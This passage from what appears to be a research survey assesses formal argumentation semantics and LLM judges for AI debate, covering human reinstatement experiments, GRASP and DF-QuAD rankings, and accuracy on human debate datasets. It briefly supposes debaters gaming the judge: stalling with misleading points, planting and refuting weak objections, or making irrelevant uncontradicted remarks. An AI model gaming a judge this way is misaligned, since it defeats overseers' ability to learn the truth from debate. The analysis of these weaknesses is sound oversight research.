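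This resembles acceptance in Dung's sense, except that the counterattack doesn't have to succeed. Suppose d attacks c, c attacks b, and b attacks a. Argument a passes because c attacks b, b passes because d attacks c, and d passes because it has no attackers. Only c fails. But the grounded extension is {b, d}, which excludes a. Both the claim that the town should close the bridge and the objection that defeats it therefore count as structurally sufficient.

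A judge who used this definition to decide the winner would let a claim stand on a reply that the other side had already refuted. Debaters would have little reason to give good replies, since a bad one protects the claim just as well, as long as whoever builds the graph draws an arrow for it. If both sides gave some reply to every objection, both could pass the test and the judge would have no winner.

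GRASP itself is an algorithm that ranks arguments by a number, and it avoids this particular mistake. With its default settings, and with every attack at full strength, the values settle where

strength = (1 + 0.6 × total strength of defenders) / (1 + total strength of attackers)

Here a defender is an argument that attacks one of the attackers. In the four-argument chain, d has strength 1, c has 0.5, b has about 1.07 and a has about 0.63, so b correctly outranks a. Misra and colleagues describe the algorithm as a graded analogue of structural sufficiency, but on this graph it gives the same winner as the grounded rule, and their yes-or-no definition does not.

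Oddly, the formula can give a claim a higher score when an attack on it is refuted than when nobody attacks it. In the three-argument debate, where c answers b and nobody answers c, the claim a scores 1.07. It would have scored 1 if nobody had attacked it. A debater could exploit this by raising a weak objection to its own claim and then refuting it.

### Whether people accept what the semantics accept

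An answered objection has the opposite effect on people, leaving them less confident in a conclusion than if they had seen no objection. In their first study, Rahwan and colleagues approached 20 people in offices and public places in Dubai and asked them to rate conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one of the six examples, argument A is that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. Argument B is that the car got a new battery today, so the battery is working. Argument C is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Across the examples, average confidence in A's conclusion was 5.9 when people saw A alone, 4.0 after they saw B, and 5.2 after they also saw C.

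Both grounded and preferred semantics accept A again once C defeats B, so they predict the recovery but not that it is incomplete. DF-QuAD gives A a strength of 0.5 alone, 0.25 after B and 0.375 after C, which matches the pattern in the participants' responses. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that one objection prompts people to think of others. Another possible explanation is that participants still half believed B, which would be a good reason not to return to full confidence in A. When the researchers checked their materials with 18 other people, C lowered confidence in B only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale.

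The basic result has held up. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen recruited 390 volunteers for the three online experiments in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. In the direct replication, which 103 people completed, the average rating of A was 5.61 alone and 5.21 after B and C. Showing all three arguments at once made little difference. In the third experiment, participants first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car halts if its battery isn't working. Their ratings were higher overall, but the recovery was still incomplete.

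Floating reinstatement is a better test for choosing between semantics, because preferred semantics accepts A and grounded semantics doesn't. In a second study, Rahwan and colleagues gave 47 people either simple or floating cases. In one floating case, two conflicting arguments each imply that Cody isn't a bird, one because he is a rabbit and the other because he is a cat. Confidence in A recovered about equally in both groups. This favours preferred semantics, but with about two dozen people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

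Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, found a more basic problem with these examples when they showed them to 27 students and 14 experts in formal argumentation. Rahwan and colleagues had meant most of the attacks to run one way, but only 17% of the students' judgements and 44% of the experts' matched this. Most participants thought the arguments attacked each other. The people in Dubai may therefore have been judging a different graph from the one Rahwan and colleagues intended.

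For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume chose examples whose arrows most people had interpreted as intended. They tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg in groups of three to five. Each student marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed the answers with the group, and then gave a final individual answer. In one floating case, an old encyclopaedia calls amylase an enzyme and a newer article denies it. Two later studies correct the article, but one concludes that amylase is an active enzyme and the other that it is an inactive one.

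Most students accepted the original claim, rejected the objection, and left the two conflicting defenders undecided. The table shows how often each semantics predicted their answers about the claim and the objection.

| Subject of the arguments | Preferred semantics | Grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| Precision of a calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

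Each row covers only 20 students in five groups, and the members of a group had just discussed their answers, so the percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Agreement may have been lower on news reports because of their content. One claim was that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and some students probably rejected it because it sounded implausible. A formal rule would ignore that implausibility unless someone entered it as a low base score or as another argument.

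Another 45 students saw simple cases with a single defender. Most of them accepted the claim and its defender and rejected the objection, as both semantics predict. The last 25 students saw a harder graph, in which three arguments attack one another in a circle, all three attack b, and b attacks a. Grounded and preferred semantics both leave every argument undecided. A semantics called CF2 accepts one argument from the circle at a time, and since each defeats b, it accepts a. CF2 predicted 56% of the answers about a and b, the other two semantics predicted 12%, and none of the three predicted the remaining 32%.

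The grounded rule did better in a follow-up study, *Empirical study on human evaluation of complex argumentation frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019). Participants evaluated twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, set in a fictional scenario to reduce the influence of outside knowledge. They saw a drawing of the attacks as well as the text. Grounded and CF2 semantics were the best predictors of their judgments. The study also found that some participants used a simpler strategy that grounded semantics predicts very well. Most of the graphs were more complex than those in earlier studies, and participants could see the attacks drawn as arrows, so it is hard to tell which change helped the grounded rule.

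*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren) reports an experiment in which people's judgements also matched the formal theory in most cases. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Vesic and others as evidence that the principles behind QuAD, the gradual semantics from which DF-QuAD derives, fit human judgements closely.

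Even perfect agreement with human judgments wouldn't show that a semantics is correct. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues ask why findings about how people argue should bear on theories of how they ought to argue. The question matters for AI debate because one motive for using a formal judge is that human verdicts are unreliable. Agreement is still useful, because people have to be able to follow a verdict to check it, and a rule that doesn't accept what nearly everyone accepts will be hard to defend to them.

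### When debate favours the truth

None of these experiments tests whether accepted claims are true. Kovařík and Carey's model, by contrast, measures a debate's error as the distance between the answer the judge favours and the true one. Two debaters who know the state of the world choose answers at the same time, then take turns arguing before the judge decides. A debate promotes truth if optimal play always leads to an error of zero.

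In the simplest version, the world is a list of features, like the pixels of an image, and each argument reveals one feature. The debaters can't lie about features, on the assumption that an opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge updates correctly on each new feature but will hear only N arguments from each side. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate promotes truth, because an honest debater can reveal them all without the opponent's help. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible.

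Suppose the question is whether all twenty bolts in the bridge are sound, and they are. The honest debater has to show the judge all twenty, one per turn, while the opponent can fill its turns with irrelevant facts. If each side has nineteen turns, the honest debater can't finish. Other questions stay undecided until the last inspection. If each bolt is equally likely to be sound or faulty, the chance that the number of faulty bolts is odd is still fifty percent after nineteen inspections. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising misleading points that each take one or more turns to answer.

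Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence that add up, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each side then presents its strongest evidence, and the judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides had left to say. Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the order of speaking as a check. If that changes the result much, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. Some formal judges, such as one built on Alfano and colleagues' graphs, where only later arguments can attack earlier ones, would have trouble with this check.

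Kovařík and Carey thought Dung's frameworks less relevant to their work for two reasons. Research on these frameworks concentrates on reasoning in which people can retract claims. It also takes the language and structure of a debate as given, while Kovařík and Carey wanted to study how arguments relate to the world.

The point about retraction seems weak. Nobody in their model retracts a feature, but the judge's conclusion can still reverse repeatedly as new features appear, much as a new argument can overturn a verdict in Dung's framework. The point about structure is serious, because a Dung graph does not represent the world that makes claims true or false, so the three-argument bridge graph is the same whether or not the ultrasound device worked.

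The best reply is that a formal judge can start from something richer than a Dung graph. In ASPIC+, the framework Bricman and colleagues applied by hand, one argument attacks another when its conclusion contradicts a premise, a conclusion or an inference step in the other. Prakken, who wasn't answering Kovařík and Carey, uses this framework to model how new arguments can enter a discussion. Researchers could take the premises from a modelled world and then ask when the claims a semantics accepts are true in it. Kovařík and Carey recommend Prakken's earlier article on persuasion dialogues as particularly suited to their purposes.

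This reply shows how to pose the question of truth for a formal judge. To answer it, someone would still have to prove a counterpart to the result about N features, showing that a semantics accepts only true claims once the debaters have had time to make every relevant argument. The three-argument bridge debate doesn't meet that condition, because it ends before anyone mentions the calibration.

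## Whether computed verdicts are more consistent than model judges

A judging method is consistent if different judges, or one judge on repeated runs, give the same debate the same verdict. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a judge who always sides with the first speaker is perfectly consistent. But inconsistency limits accuracy. When two judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a pair who agree on 80% of debates can't average more than 90% accuracy.

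Raw agreement can also make judges look better than they are. If two judges each side with the proposer in 90% of debates, for unrelated reasons, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement on MT-Bench, a test for model judges, was 84.9% with ties left out, but its kappa was only 0.511.

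Holistic model judges sometimes agree well with human raters and with one another. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a model replaced one of the people rating debate speeches. Some models agreed with the remaining raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, although strong models tended to give lower scores. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four model judges ranked AI models on legal tasks in nearly the same order. Holistic judges seem to do much worse at ranking dozens of short arguments, the task Misra and colleagues gave them.

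### How GRASP computes a ranking

In GRASP, a model reads two arguments at a time and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the first attacks the second. It scores every ordered pair, so a debate of 20 arguments has 380 scores. A formula then turns these scores into a strength for each argument.

Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the program repeats this update until the strengths stop changing:

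new strength = (1 − γ) × old strength + γ × (1 + β × defence) / (1 + α × attack)

Here "attack" is the sum of each attacker's current strength times its attack score. "Defence" is a similar sum over the argument's defenders. If c attacks b with a score of 0.8 and b attacks a with a score of 0.5, then c defends a with a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. α and β control how much attacks and defences count, and γ controls how far the strengths move at each step. The defaults are α = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9. With these scores, the strengths in the three-argument bridge debate settle at 1 for c, 0.56 for b and 0.97 for a.

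### Agreement between six judges

To test GRASP, Misra and colleagues had five language models write 7,000 arguments on 50 motions, such as whether to abolish the minimum wage. In the "pool" debates, the models independently wrote 40 arguments per motion. In each "multi-turn" debate, a single model wrote 20 arguments, alternating between the two sides.

Six other models served as judges, including GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each judge ranked the arguments in every debate holistically, from strongest to weakest. Each also scored the attacks between arguments, and GRASP computed a second ranking from those scores. In a third condition, the judges ranked the arguments holistically after reading a definition of structural sufficiency, the standard GRASP is based on.

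The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The table also shows how much two judges' top three arguments overlapped.

| Measure | Holistic | Holistic, with definition | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, pool | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.623 |
| Kendall's tau, multi-turn | 0.309 | 0.064 | 0.626 |
| Top-three overlap, pool | 0.385 | 0.208 | 0.509 |
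| Top-three overlap, multi-turn | 0.410 | 0.251 | 0.487 |

Two holistic judges ordered about two thirds of all pairs of arguments the same way, and with GRASP the share rose to 81%. The gain was smaller at the top of the ranking, the part that probably matters most for a verdict.

Giving the judges a definition of what to look for did little to improve their agreement in the pool debates and nearly eliminated it in the multi-turn ones. Two reworded versions of the ordinary holistic prompt also lowered Kendall's tau. However, one figure for the judges who read the definition must be wrong. Misra and colleagues report that one judge's pool rankings were on average 3,597 swaps from the consensus, but two rankings of 40 arguments can differ by at most 780. Either some rankings were malformed or the calculation was wrong, so this condition needs a rerun.

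Other evidence suggests that explicit criteria can make a model judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a model's standards shift with the pair of answers it is comparing. The shift shrank substantially when the model first wrote its own criteria for the question and then applied them to every pair. That experiment tested a judge's consistency with itself. Its criteria were also probably easier to apply than structural sufficiency, which requires a judge to track how all the attacks and replies relate to each other.

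One argument in a multi-turn debate was that search warrants should be required because they bring independent oversight to police searches. When models judged holistically, the five ranks reported for this argument were 5th, 7th, 17th, 19th and 20th out of 20. GRASP ranked it first using the scores from five judges and second using those from the sixth. GPT-5.2 Chat ranked it last when judging holistically, but GRASP ranked it first using that model's own attack scores.

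These results concern the ranking of individual arguments. Misra and colleagues didn't report how often the six judges' scores would produce the same winning side, and they compared different models, not repeated runs of the same one. In a separate test on human debates, they did add up each side's scores, and the difference between the sides was almost uncorrelated (−0.009) with how convincing human voters found them. However, the attack scores in that test came from an older inference model instead of the six judges.

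### Where the agreement comes from

Higher agreement could mean the judges had found something real about the arguments, or it could come from averaging. In a debate of 20 arguments, each one's strength depends directly on 19 attack scores, and random errors in those scores partly cancel out. Averaging can produce very high agreement even without an argument graph. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), three model judges used different parts of the scoring scale, but each judge's average scores put seven experimental settings in the same order.

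Misra and colleagues' results suggest that averaging explains most of the gain. One variant of GRASP rescales all the attack scores before the calculation, and it ranks the arguments almost exactly from least to most attacked. Its ranking has a rank correlation with total incoming attack of −1.000 in the pool debates and −0.998 in the multi-turn ones. The judges still agreed at 0.604 and 0.607 under this variant, so adding up the attack scores would have given nearly the same improvement. GRASP differs from a sum in its treatment of defence, which seems to have contributed about 0.02.

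Defence does matter on some graphs. The researchers built small artificial graphs for which structural sufficiency requires one argument to rank above another. GRASP violated 0.3% of these requirements, while a method that counts only incoming attacks violated 22.8%. But in the generated debates, where the judges found attacks almost everywhere, even the default version of GRASP had a correlation of about −0.96 with total incoming attack.

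This may also explain why the settings made so little difference. The best of 64 combinations of α, β and γ gave a tau of 0.624, practically the same as with the defaults. Total incoming attack doesn't depend on these settings, so changing them should have little effect on a ranking that mostly follows it. The best combination and the defaults both had α = 1, so comparing them gives little evidence about smaller values of α.

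Ranking arguments by how little others attack them can favor irrelevant ones. In a pool debate on gene editing, the argument that permitting it would increase a country's geopolitical influence came first or second under GRASP for all the judges, but the holistic ranks reported for it ranged from 14th to 38th out of 40. In GPT-5.2 Chat's scores, 21 arguments attacked it, with an average strength of only 0.17. It may have ranked so high under GRASP because the other arguments had little to do with it. A debater trained on such scores might learn to make remarks that nobody has a reason to contradict.

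Agreement could also come from a bias the judges share. Language models learn from similar text, and all six might mistake a change of subject for an attack. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of model judges of automated debates, found that the strongest models often agreed, but partly because they belonged to the same model families. Accuracy estimates based on the judges' consensus didn't reliably match the official scores.

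To check the attack scores against human judgement, Misra and colleagues used 12 pages from iDebate, a website where editors pair each point with a counterpoint. The judges gave a counterpoint's attack on its paired point an average score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for other attacks on the same point. A randomly chosen counterpoint attack scores higher than a randomly chosen other attack about 83% of the time. This is good evidence that the scores reflect distinctions that people also make.

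The judges were worse at finding the main objection. The paired counterpoint was the strongest attacker for only 23% of points, and it was among the top five for 67%. Each page had about 25 arguments, so both figures are well above chance. Some of the higher-scoring arguments may also have been genuine objections that the editors paired with something else. But the test doesn't show that the final rankings are right, because iDebate has no correct ranking to compare them with.

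### Different graphs and strengths that never settle

GRASP's arithmetic is deterministic, but different judges can give it different attack scores for the same debate. Across the generated debates, the correlation between two judges' scores was mostly between 0.55 and 0.95. In a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, some judges saw at least a slight attack in 95% to 98% of ordered pairs, and others in only 50% to 65%. When the researchers kept only attacks above 0.6, the six graphs looked different.

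GRASP can tolerate such differences because it works with the raw scores. A judge who applies the grounded rule needs definite arrows, so someone has to choose a score threshold for drawing them, and a single arrow changed the verdict in the four-argument bridge debate. GRASP's level of agreement may therefore not carry over to grounded semantics. Testing this would be simple because the scores already exist.

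The formula must also converge on one answer. Misra and colleagues prove that it does when α is at most 1/(4M), where M is the largest total attack score that any argument receives, and β satisfies a similar limit for defence. With the default α = 1, this guarantee applies only if no argument's total attack score exceeds 0.25. In GPT-5.2 Chat's scores, the argument about search warrants, which GRASP ranked first, received ten attacks averaging 0.422. Their total of 4.22 is about 17 times the limit.

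A formula can settle even when no theorem guarantees it. GRASP settled on all of the artificial graphs, but these were mostly small patterns such as chains and forks, or graphs without loops. It can fail to settle when two sides attack each other heavily. Suppose two arguments for closing the bridge each attack both arguments against closing it with a score of 1, and the attacks in the other direction score 0.9. Under the default settings, the strengths of the first pair fall from 1 to 0.77 and then rise at every step without limit, while those of the second pair shrink towards zero.

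These numbers still give a ranking, but the strengths depend on when the program stops. If another judge swapped the scores for the two directions, the arguments against closing the bridge would rank highest instead. A difference of 0.1 between two judges' scores is therefore enough to reverse the result. Smaller values of α and β would restore the guarantee, and a cautious user of GRASP would choose them based on the largest total attack and defence in the graph.

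### Models that imitate the rule

A developer could skip the graph and ask a model to judge as a semantics would. The judges who read the definition of structural sufficiency were in effect trying to do this. Sanayei and colleagues tested the idea more directly with QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. QuAD computes one score for an argument from its attackers alone and another from its supporters alone. If the argument has both, QuAD averages the two scores.

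One of their debates concerns the claim that random breath tests deter drunk driving. Every argument has a base score of 0.5. One attacker of strength 0.75 would alone reduce the claim's score to 0.125, and three supporters of strengths 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would alone raise it to 0.859. The claim's final score is the average of these two results, 0.492, which is close to its base score of 0.5.

The researchers took debates that people had already turned into graphs, removed the arrows, and asked four 2024 models to rank the numbered arguments by strength. The material was 19 short debates from online collections of pro and con arguments, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. Under simple instructions, the models' rankings agreed poorly with QuAD's, with an average rank correlation of 0.11 on both sets. When the models saw three worked examples and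 reasoned step by step, the correlation rose to 0.46 on the short debates and 0.35 on the play.

The models also depended on the order of the arguments, which QuAD ignores. Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the debates without changing the underlying graphs and retested one model, Llama 3 70B. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, its correlation with QuAD fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The models also did worse on longer debates. Under the same instructions, the four models' average correlation was 0.43 on the play's last act, which has 11 arguments, and 0.33 on the first, which has 39.

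A model that often disagrees with QuAD may still judge well. Every argument starts at 0.5, so QuAD's scores don't reflect how good each argument is, which a sensible reader would consider. QuAD also leaves many ties. In the breath-test debate, four of the eight arguments end at exactly 0.5, but the models had to put them in some order. The experiment does show that these models could not replace QuAD.

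The models were better at finding the arrows. With three worked examples, their reconstructed graphs for the short debates had an average F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented arrows, of 0.71. Sanayei and colleagues didn't compare the models' rankings with those a program would produce by running QuAD on these graphs. That comparison would have shown how much of the error came from reading the debate and how much from the calculation.

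An earlier paper, *Argumentation Computation with Large Language Models* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), tested only how well models do the calculation. It gave them a complete list of the attacks in random graphs of 6 to 25 arguments and guided them through the steps for finding the grounded extension. GPT-4o got the whole extension right in 54% of cases, Llama 3 70B in 37% and GPT-3.5 in 15%.

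Some of the models' mistakes would change a verdict, such as inventing attacks, forgetting which arguments they had already rejected, or stopping too early. In the three-argument bridge debate, a model that stopped after accepting c would leave the claim undecided and report a deadlock, when the claim should win.

Training helped a great deal. Two models that Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 graphs with worked solutions reached 91% and 95% accuracy. Their accuracy declined gradually on graphs of 26 to 35 arguments, which were larger than any in the training set. Models trained only on the answers did much worse on these larger graphs, in some cases falling to about 20%. Current models would probably beat the untrained models' scores easily.

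Even so, there is no reason to accept any errors at this step. Han and colleagues' procedure for finding the grounded extension takes a few lines of code and needs at most n + 1 passes for n arguments. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of formal reasoning for language models, uses ordinary software to compute its correct answers. Most of its tasks use the grounded rule because it gives a single extension that a program can find efficiently.

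A developer who wants a formal judge should therefore use a model to read the debate and a program to apply the rule, and should treat the program's result as the verdict. In Qlt-Arg, a language model chooses the winner after seeing the extension, so two models can receive the same extension and choose different winners.

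## How often computed verdicts match real debate outcomes

To test whether a formal judge gets debates right, some experiments have compared its verdicts with the results of human debates, and others have used claims or questions with known answers.

### Juries, audiences, courts and facts

A tournament jury is the closest human counterpart to a formal judge, since its job is to decide which team argued better. If a semantics usually agreed with juries, it would match the judgement of people practised in assessing arguments. But juries also notice fluency and delivery, which an argument graph leaves out, so even a good formal judge would sometimes disagree with them.

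An audience vote measures persuasion. Intelligence Squared (IQ2), a series of public debates in the United States, polls its audience before and after each debate, and the winner is the side whose share of the vote grows more. In a debate on whether millennials stand a chance, one side gained 20 percentage points and the other 5. But according to *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), the two sides' gains differed by less than 10 points in 30% of 108 debates, so a slightly different audience might have picked another winner.

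Audiences seem to respond to arguments as well as style. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) predicted the winners of 118 such debates with 74% accuracy by combining features of each side's language with estimates of how strong its topics were. Language features alone gave 66%.

Court rulings are different again because judges rely on statutes, precedents and written briefs as well as the hearing. A rule that predicted rulings from the hearing alone would be useful to lawyers, but it wouldn't show that the rulings were right. Testing whether a verdict is true requires a question with a known answer.

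Each debate gives only one winner, which *Debatable Intelligence* calls a coarse measure. Guessing picks the correct winner in about half of two-sided debates, so an experiment needs hundreds of debates to detect a modest improvement over guessing.

### Tournament debates

*Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes, 2022) seems to be the first attempt to predict jury decisions on complete tournament debates with a formal semantics. The data were 29 debates in Catalan from a university tournament, with an average length of about 4,800 words. Annotators had already divided the debates into 7,810 short units and marked which units supported, contradicted or rephrased others.

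A program merged units linked by support or rephrasing into single arguments and turned the contradictions into attacks. It then computed the preferred and naïve extensions. A naïve extension is a conflict-free set that cannot grow without creating a conflict, whether or not the set attacks every argument that attacks its members. In the three-argument bridge debate, {a, c} is the only preferred extension, but {b} is also a naïve extension because adding a or c would create a conflict.

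In the simplest version of the method, the side with more accepted arguments won. In the full version, a graph neural network, a learning program that takes a graph as input, learned to predict the jury's choice from the text of the accepted arguments. The researchers trained the network on 23 debates and tested it on the other six. They ran the experiment three times.

Counting accepted arguments did no better than guessing. On a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), random choice scored 0.55, while counting scored 0.53 with preferred extensions and 0.48 with naïve extensions. Adding a network raised the naïve score to 0.64 but did not improve the preferred score, which was 0.52. A network trained on the full argument graphs without any semantics scored 0.33. Longformer, a language model for long texts, also scored 0.33 and picked the same side every time.

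The score of 0.64 is weak evidence for formal semantics. It comes from three tests on six debates, which give 18 verdicts, so its lead of 0.09 over guessing amounts to about two verdicts. The best version also used the naïve rule, which ignores whether an argument can be defended. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues attribute that version's success partly to the number of training examples, since the 29 debates had 471 naïve extensions but only 32 preferred ones.

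The failure of the simple count is more informative because people had built the graphs, so errors in automatic argument mining can't explain it. Bricman and colleagues got 80% agreement with human verdicts from graphs that people built, but those people also supplied preferences between conflicting arguments. Counting may be a bad way to choose a winner, because a side can make many acceptable points and still lose the one that decides the motion.

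### ArgLLM and the claim's starting score

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLM, which evaluates a claim without a debate. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of those two, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The same model rates how compelling each argument is, and DF-QuAD uses the ratings to compute the claim's final strength. The method labels the claim true if this strength is above 0.5.

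In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument has a base score of 0.85 and the opposing one 0.70. If the claim started at a neutral 0.5, it would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The reported result is 0.75, which implies that the claim started at about 0.71. Most of its final strength therefore came from the score the model gave the claim before the rule counted any arguments.

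Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three collections of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine. With one argument on each side, average accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower when every claim started with a score of 0.5 than when the model set the starting score.

Even with the model's rating of the claim, ArgLLM was hardly more accurate than a simpler method in which the model stated its confidence in the claim. The difference averaged about 0.3 points over the 21 combinations of model and collection, and it was also small with a larger model. On the medical claims, GPT-4o scored 82% when it stated its confidence, 83% with ArgLLM and a rated claim, and 74% with ArgLLM and a neutral claim. It scored 85% when asked directly whether the claims were true.

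Freedman and colleagues wanted verdicts that people could trace and challenge, so matching ordinary methods was enough for their purpose, but it doesn't show that the semantics improves the verdicts.

### Six collections of human debates

The largest comparison comes from Han and colleagues, who tested their own method, Qnt-Arg, on debates from six sources. Each method had to classify a stated outcome, such as "the petitioner won the case", as true or false. The researchers removed announcements of the result from the transcripts.

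Qnt-Arg runs one copy of a language model for each speaker. Each copy writes an argument from that speaker's point of view and labels it as supporting or attacking the stated outcome. In the deeper version, each copy then writes one supporting and one attacking argument targeting first-layer arguments. A debate with four speakers yields a graph of 13 nodes. The model rates each argument and, separately, how well it supports or attacks its target. DF-QuAD combines these ratings.

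A decision model gives the stated outcome its base score. This kind of language model returns a probability for each answer on a list instead of writing text. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the deeper versions of ArgLLM and Qnt-Arg, and of the language model and the decision model when they only read the debate. The number of instances for each source is derived from the reported percentages.

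| Source | Stated outcome | Instances | Language model | Decision model | ArgLLM | Qnt-Arg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View, an online forum | A reply changed the poster's view | 498 | 68.5 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 70.9 |
| DebateArt | The Pro side won | 94 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 76.6 |
| CEDAR, Chinese debates | The affirmative side won | 489 | 58.3 | 66.5 | 51.7 | 67.9 |
| IQ2 | The For side gained more support | 105 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
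| US Supreme Court | The petitioner won | 500 | 77.0 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
| Wikipedia deletion discussions | The discussion led to a given decision | 500 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 97.8 |
| All | | 2,186 | 74.38 | 76.99 | 64.64 | 78.41 |

Qnt-Arg beat the decision model by 31 instances out of 2,186, and 22 of those were Supreme Court cases. A simpler method, taking the majority answer from five runs of the language model, did even better on the Supreme Court cases, scoring 83.6%. Qnt-Arg gained nothing on IQ2 or Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues' trained model had reached 74% on IQ2 debates nine years earlier, though on a somewhat different set and with access to style.

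The comparison with ArgLLM favors Qnt-Arg because ArgLLM started every outcome at a neutral 0.5. With the same neutral start, Qnt-Arg's accuracy fell to 74.75%, below that of the decision model used alone. It fell to 72.37% when Han and colleagues also replaced the separate ratings of arguments and relations with a single rating. That is still above the 65.69% overall scored by ArgLLM's shallower version, so building the graph around the actual speakers appears to help.

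Much of Qnt-Arg's lead thus depends on a model's prior judgment of who won. Under DF-QuAD, the higher an outcome's starting score, the larger the margin of attack over support needed to reverse the verdict. If the outcome starts at a score b above 0.5, the attacking force must exceed the supporting force by more than 1 − 0.5/b, which is 0.17 for a starting score of 0.6 and 0.44 for 0.9.

When the decision model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8, the semantics corrected 25 of the model's errors and added 33 new ones. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The reported percentages imply that this group contained about 1,270 instances. In the other 900 or so, the semantics corrected about 39 more errors than it added. It seems most useful when the model's confidence is low, as in the IQ2 debate where two rebuttals were enough to flip the verdict.

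Replies to arguments made almost no difference overall. The version with only one layer of arguments scored 78.32%, two fewer correct answers than the version with two layers. Elasky and colleagues' experiment on AI debates also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. But a model wrote the replies specifically for Qnt-Arg's second layer, so this result doesn't show that the speakers' own replies were unimportant.

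Han and colleagues also tested whether the calculation was needed by giving a language model the full graph, with all the ratings and the decision model's probability, and asking it to judge. It scored 75.07%, compared with 78.41% for the rule. This supports running the rule as a program instead of asking a model to weigh the graph.

Part of the gap may come from how each method used the prior opinion. The language model scored lower than the decision model whose probability it was given, so it must sometimes have overruled a correct answer. The gap was smaller without a prior opinion. The rule scored 74.75% from a neutral start, and a language model that read only the arguments' text scored 73.92%.

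### What these accuracy figures leave open

Qnt-Arg forecasts how an audience will react to a debate, so its graphs are not graphs of the debate in the usual sense. For an IQ2 debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the main claim was that the For side would gain more support, and some of the arguments concerned whether emotional anecdotes would convert undecided voters. Judging which side deserved to win would require a different main claim and different arguments.

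The models may also have seen some of the results in training. Supreme Court rulings, IQ2 votes and Wikipedia discussions are all public, so a model could have learned a result even if it was removed from the transcript. This could inflate the decision model's score and the ratings of individual arguments. Testing on debates held after the models' training ended would avoid this problem.

The debates in the six sources are between humans, and their outcomes are votes, changes of mind and institutional decisions. Predicting these outcomes accurately wouldn't show that a method favours true claims in debates between AI systems.

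### Accepted evidence and known facts

Han and colleagues tested Qlt-Arg against known answers. In Qlt-Arg, a language model checks facts against web documents, guided by the grounded extension. On CONFACT, a set of questions with conflicting sources, Qlt-Arg scored 80.33% with ten pieces of evidence per question, while the same language model scored 78.23% with the evidence alone.

The extension improved accuracy only when combined with the credibility scores that determine the direction of the attacks. The model's accuracy was 78.52% with the scores alone and 76.72% with the extension alone, which is lower than with neither. The whole improvement is about 13 questions out of roughly 610.

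The grounded rule accepted all ten pieces of evidence for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% of the cases in AVeriTeC and 93.5% of those in DeepFact-Bench. Han and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses the extension only if it excludes something and otherwise gives the model the plain evidence. This version beat the plain method in all six tests, by 0.17 to 3.08 points, but on CONFACT it did worse than always using the extension.

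ArgRAG, which uses a semantics alone to determine the answer, scored 3 to 16 points lower than the language model with plain evidence in all six tests. It builds a graph from the same kind of evidence and computes the answer with Quadratic Energy, giving every argument an initial strength of 0.5.

### Tests closer to AI debate

Two experiments apply a semantics to arguments from several AI systems and check the verdict against a known answer. In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to three copies of GPT-4o mini acting as experts. Each expert proposed an answer, and the experts then wrote arguments for and against the proposals. The same model, acting as coordinator, set the base scores. DF-QuAD then computed each answer's strength, and the strongest answer won.

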